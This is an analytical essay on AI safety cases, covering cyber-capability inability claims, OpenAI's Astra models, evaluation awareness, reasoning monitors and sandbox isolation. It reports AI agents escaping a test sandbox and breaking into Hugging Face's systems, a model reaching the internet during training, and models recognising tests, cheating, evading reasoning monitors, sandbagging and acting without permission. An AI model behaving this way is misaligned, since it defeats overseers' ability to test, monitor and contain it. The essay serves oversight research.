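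The argument starts with threat models, each of which combines an attacker, a type of attack and a target. In the template's main example, someone with technical skills but no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. At a minimum, the developer tests the threat models that demand the least skill. If the model cannot help with those, it probably cannot help with harder ones. This inference assumes that whatever is easy for people is also easy for the model.

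A developer cannot test for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, so it instead promises to watch for new kinds, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues admit that the harm might come too quickly for this to work, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. If the developer has published the model's weights, it cannot withdraw the copies that other people have.

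Next, the developer chooses tasks to represent the threat. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. One set tests whether the model can find flaws, and another tests whether it can exploit them. The model fails the safety test if it raises a non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier of attacker. To learn what score that corresponds to, the developer can ask non-experts and apprentices to attempt the exercises using only internet search. But study volunteers may not try as hard as criminals, and the developer has a commercial reason to pick exercises that the model does badly on.

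The developer can then run the tests by observing people working with the model, or by letting the model work alone as an agent, a program that takes a series of actions towards a goal. Goemans and colleagues want agents tested separately because a skilled attacker could achieve more by building an agent than by chatting with the model.

Finally, the developer has to show that a low score reflects the model's ability rather than a poor test. Testers therefore try to elicit the model's best performance by rewriting the prompts, adding tools such as a web browser and training the model further on similar tasks, until more work brings little improvement. Others may still get better results, such as a government that trains the model on a private collection of software flaws. The template allows for this by setting the limit conservatively.

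Suppose a non-expert reaches apprentice level with the help of a model that solves 60% of the exercises. A new model solves 20% with simple prompts and 35% with tools and extra training. If the developer allows 15 points for later improvements by other people, the limit is 45% and the model passes. But the testers' tools and extra training added 15 points, so another gain of that size would use up the whole allowance.

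The template treats each claim as true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that future versions add probabilities. The conclusion depends on at least six claims: that the threat models are complete, the exercises are realistic, the limit is right, the test conditions are suitable, the results are free of errors and the elicitation is thorough. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each claim and treats them as independent, she can be only about 74% sure that all six are true. A false claim would remove part of the reason for thinking the model safe, though the model could still be safe.

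*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar case, in which the developer shows that a model has not crossed a series of "red lines", but warns that such a case might not be sufficient or sound even for the next few models.

The template largely leaves out what a model might do without being told to. Goemans and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). They also called threats from autonomous models speculative. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, with no malicious user involved.

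### From "not capable" to "cannot rule out"

An inability claim can stop being true even if the model stays the same, because people find better prompts and tools for it. The margin is meant to cover this, but it cannot cover a more capable successor, so the developer has to make the whole argument again for that model. If each new model in the example scored 8 points higher than the last, the next one would pass at 43% and the one after that would fail at 51%.

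OpenAI links its safeguards to two levels of capability. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that a model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one at the Critical level could open unprecedented new ones. The framework requires sufficient safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model during development as well. The claim that a model is below Critical therefore allows OpenAI to train and test it with less protection.

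In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can develop working attacks on well-defended systems through flaws that nobody knew about, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. It is Critical if it can do the former without human help, for flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when someone gives it only a general goal. OpenAI's position changed quickly:

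| Date | OpenAI's position on cyber capability |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | It plans as though each new model could reach High. |
| February 2026 | It releases the first model that it treats as High. |
| 7 August 2026 | It cannot rule out that Astra, a coming model, is Critical. |
| 1 September 2026 | It declares that Astra is Critical. |
| November 2026 | It classes two more models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, as Critical. |

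Under the policy in the first row, a developer does not have to prove that its model lacks a capability. OpenAI described this policy in a post on cyber resilience, and Coulton (2025) reported it for Bloomberg in *OpenAI*. A developer that assumes the model has the capability can prepare safeguards before the test results arrive, and if it has overestimated the model, it loses only money and convenience.

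In August, OpenAI withdrew an exclusion claim without claiming that the model was dangerous. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached its conclusion after a few days of strong test results and expert assessments. Unlike TEPCO before the Fukushima accident, OpenAI took precautions while it continued to study the question. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

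OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for the declaration 25 days later. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model's training data might have included those flaws, so it built another test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that were not publicly known. In expert-led assessments, it also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

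A developer can prove that a model has an ability much more easily than that it lacks one. If the model exploits a previously unknown flaw even once, it has that ability, but a hundred failures may only mean that the testers used the wrong prompts.

For Astra, OpenAI has replaced the inability claim with an argument about safeguards, which must stop both misuse by attackers and unauthorised actions by the model. In tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would get past the refusals at least once about 83% of the time. OpenAI therefore uses software that detects misuse, and gives only selected users access to the most advanced cyber abilities. These layers may make a catastrophe unlikely, but no single layer rules it out.

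Developers still make inability claims about thresholds their models have not reached. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model), in which OpenAI classes both models as High but not Critical for biological and chemical capabilities. Anthropic took a similar position in its September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5, which treats one chemical and biological threshold as reached and the next as not reached.

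The evidence for OpenAI's biological classification is mixed. According to thezvi, who doubts that the GPT-6.2 models are Critical but is not confident, they did slightly worse than earlier models on tests for the High level and made small progress overall on tests for the Critical level. When a more capable model gets a lower score, the cause could be chance, a side effect of training or sandbagging. A developer has to investigate the cause before it can use the score in an inability claim.

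### Models that recognise tests

A developer that concedes its model has a dangerous capability may still want to claim that the model will not use it without permission. Most of the evidence for this claim comes from tests, because nobody can put a model in every situation it might meet, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges. These tests are informative only if the model behaves in them as it would elsewhere.

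After the July break-in, OpenAI built "honeypot" tests, which tempt a model to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, or it may have recognised the trap. According to thezvi, Astra was already highly aware of being tested, sometimes without saying so, and OpenAI's card reports more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra.

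A good result for one version is also weak evidence about the next. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest with users about its actions than GPT-6 Astra and more likely to proceed without permission. OpenAI decided not to release the newer version.

Anthropic measures how often awareness of a test affects what a model does. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, explains the procedure. An investigator examines the model's internal activity during a simulated task, and a judge scores the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test contributed to a concrete choice. The share of transcripts with such a score was:

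| Model | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema objects that the Mythos 5.2 card gives little or no indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose an audit finds misbehaviour in 2% of transcripts, all of them among the 57% in which awareness made no difference. If the model would have misbehaved equally often in the other 43%, the true rate is about 3.5%. If awareness prevented misbehaviour in every one of those transcripts, the true rate is 45%.

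A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence to a test on which Anthropic's models were known to cheat, telling the model that the test was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% of attempts to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, used a single test for this comparison and calls the results tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a weak scoring system, so its low rates on tests designed to catch cheating may be misleading.

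OpenAI researchers found that a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared tests with real use for long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, and a correct description had the opposite effect from a wrong one. For example, an agent might ignore a warning because it thinks the testers want to see persistence.

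These findings are compatible because they come from different models and tasks, and together they mean that a developer cannot assume its tests overstate the risk of failure. OpenAI found that models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use, so the tests are useful for comparing models. But an exclusion depends on how often one particular model would fail.

Tests also go out of date. As models improve, they get better at detecting made-up data and obstacles that look planted, so a new model may detect that a setting is artificial even if earlier models did not. A developer who reuses last year's test may end up measuring how well the new model recognises that it is being tested.

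### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use software to check this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. If models always wrote down such intentions, finding none in a model's reasoning would be good evidence that it had none.

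This evidence is becoming weaker. According to the system card that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra evades this kind of monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. thezvi thinks that, at least for now, monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape if they see the model's actions as well as its reasoning.

Training can make the problem worse. If the software that grades a model's work also has access to the model's reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well. OpenAI therefore recommends hiding the reasoning from automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI also wants developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set limits beyond which work must stop. A model that recognises tests without mentioning it could stay below such a limit unless the developer also examines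 its internal activity.

*Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, published by the Greek news site InfoCom on 1 December 2026, reports that OpenAI has proposed capability thresholds that all developers would share. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before its models crossed a threshold. At the first threshold, the requirements would focus on whether people can still monitor the models, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as capability grows. A developer would therefore have to show that its evidence was still reliable, whatever the model could do.

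OpenAI would define the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. This would avoid having to build a separate threat model for each danger. But the company's chief scientist concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The 2024 template's margin had to allow for those improvements, among others. Outsiders also cannot verify the values OpenAI has published.

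### Test environments that were not isolated

Developers test models for dangerous capabilities in sandboxes, computer environments meant to be isolated from other systems. The safety of such a test depends on the exclusion claim that the model will not get out. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their sandbox during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

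An inability claim is about what a model can do without safeguards, so testers have to switch some safeguards off. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes its product safeguards at the time would have prevented the break-in. The test was therefore more dangerous than ordinary use, and its safety depended much more on the sandbox.

The model's abilities also affected how well the sandbox worked. Better software in the short robot arm does not weaken the concrete wall in front of it, but a sandbox is largely software, and a model that is good at finding software flaws may find one there. Developers who use a sandbox to test whether a model can break into protected systems have already assumed that it cannot break out of the sandbox.

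OpenAI also did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that monitoring had concentrated on the use of its most capable models inside the company and on their reinforcement learning (a form of training that rewards successful behaviour), which it considered the riskiest work. Treating the remaining runs as less risky was a reasonable way to save effort, but it left the company less able to notice if the isolation failed.

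After the break-in, OpenAI tightened the isolation so that a single breach should not be enough to reach the internet. It also extended its monitoring, which takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The company tested the new monitoring by replaying the agents' recorded activity. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised the alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but agents that knew about the new monitoring might have behaved differently.

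The isolation failed again in September, when a model in training reached the internet through a gap in the restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The exclusion claim was wrong both times, but by September OpenAI was prepared for that. Its monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, someone began reviewing the alert three minutes later, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models.

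OpenAI now says that it should not rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models attack the barriers to find weaknesses. A failed attack shows only that the current models did not find a way out. Under the IAEA's rule, software barriers could not make an escape physically impossible. Computers with no outside connection would come closer, although engineers would still have to move programs in and results out.

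### The critique from safety engineering

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI developers use the term "safety case" without following enough of the method. Engineers in other industries start a safety case when they start the design, and maintain it until they retire the system. AI safety cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. The paper contrasts this with aviation, where engineers trust an engine because of decisions they made throughout its development, and use tests as only one part of the argument.

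A case that covered the whole life of a model would also include earlier decisions, such as removing information about weapons from the training data or rejecting a new design because its reasoning would be harder to follow. A developer that writes the case only after training can do little about a bad result except add safeguards or cancel the release. The case may then become what critics call "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision someone has already made.

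Feakins and colleagues also found that the cyber template gives no argument connecting its claim that a model poses no unacceptable risk of new kinds of cyberattack to the evidence offered for it, which concerns monitoring and emergency plans. The missing argument matters because monitoring and emergency plans can limit the harm from a new kind of attack, but they don't show that the model cannot make one possible.

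They also object to safety cases that consider only enormous harms, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. A model that pursues the wrong goal has the same fault whether it ruins a spreadsheet or a power grid, so an engineer who records only disasters would miss minor failures that could reveal the fault before it causes one.

Their own example is a safety case covering two dangers, models that deceive their developers and models that help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each danger, they list measures during development, at release and afterwards. But they accept that developers cannot remove all the dangerous knowledge, because there is too much training data. They therefore propose further training and other safeguards, and ask the person responsible to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. One training method they cite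 reduced scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers, from over 10% to under 1% in tests. That is a large improvement, but the result is still only an estimated frequency. A more thorough safety case would make it easier to see what the developer is relying on, but would not supply the missing mechanism for ruling out the failure.

The comparison with aviation is also limited because AI developers know much less than engine makers about which early decisions prevent a failure. They can therefore write less about those decisions, and test results make up more of their argument.

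Developers have not claimed to meet the standards of aviation. In its 2024 sketches of safety cases, Anthropic wrote that mathematically guaranteeing an AI system's safety was probably infeasible, and hoped instead for a limit on the probability of catastrophe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts it can make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

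OpenAI's paper responds to part of the critique by proposing that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. Under the guidelines, developers should check the training data, penalise models that exploit flaws in their tasks, attack their own sandboxes and keep records that nobody can alter. They would therefore have to make a safety argument while they can still change the model.

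But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and the 2024 template covers only release. In November, OpenAI described a process that connects the stages, with one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. If the reviewers at each stage check the assumptions made at the previous one, the process would be close to what Feakins and colleagues want.

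They also argue that a sound organisation matters more as models become more capable. thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October and said that AI companies were not nearly careful enough. His resignation gives reviewers a reason to want evidence from people the developer does not employ, although it doesn't show that any particular report was wrong.

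Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make before it continues to develop frontier models. Apollo, which studies scheming, uses "subversion" for a model's attempts to undermine its developer's control:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests and simulated attacks suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
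- The model never attempted it while in use inside the company.
- Monitoring would detect reasoning that was aimed at it.

The second and third claims depend partly on the fourth, so the four are not independent layers of protection. If monitoring would miss subversive reasoning, a developer has less reason to believe that no subversion was attempted inside the company, and is less likely to notice that a model behaved well in a test only because it recognised the test. A reviewer should therefore examine the fourth claim before giving much credit to the second and third.

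According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo and three other outside assessors on 16 November 2026, partly to complement its safety cases. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company and assess the four claims. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, including evidence, from their reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a removal affects its conclusions, but outside readers might still have to accept some of those conclusions without seeing the evidence.
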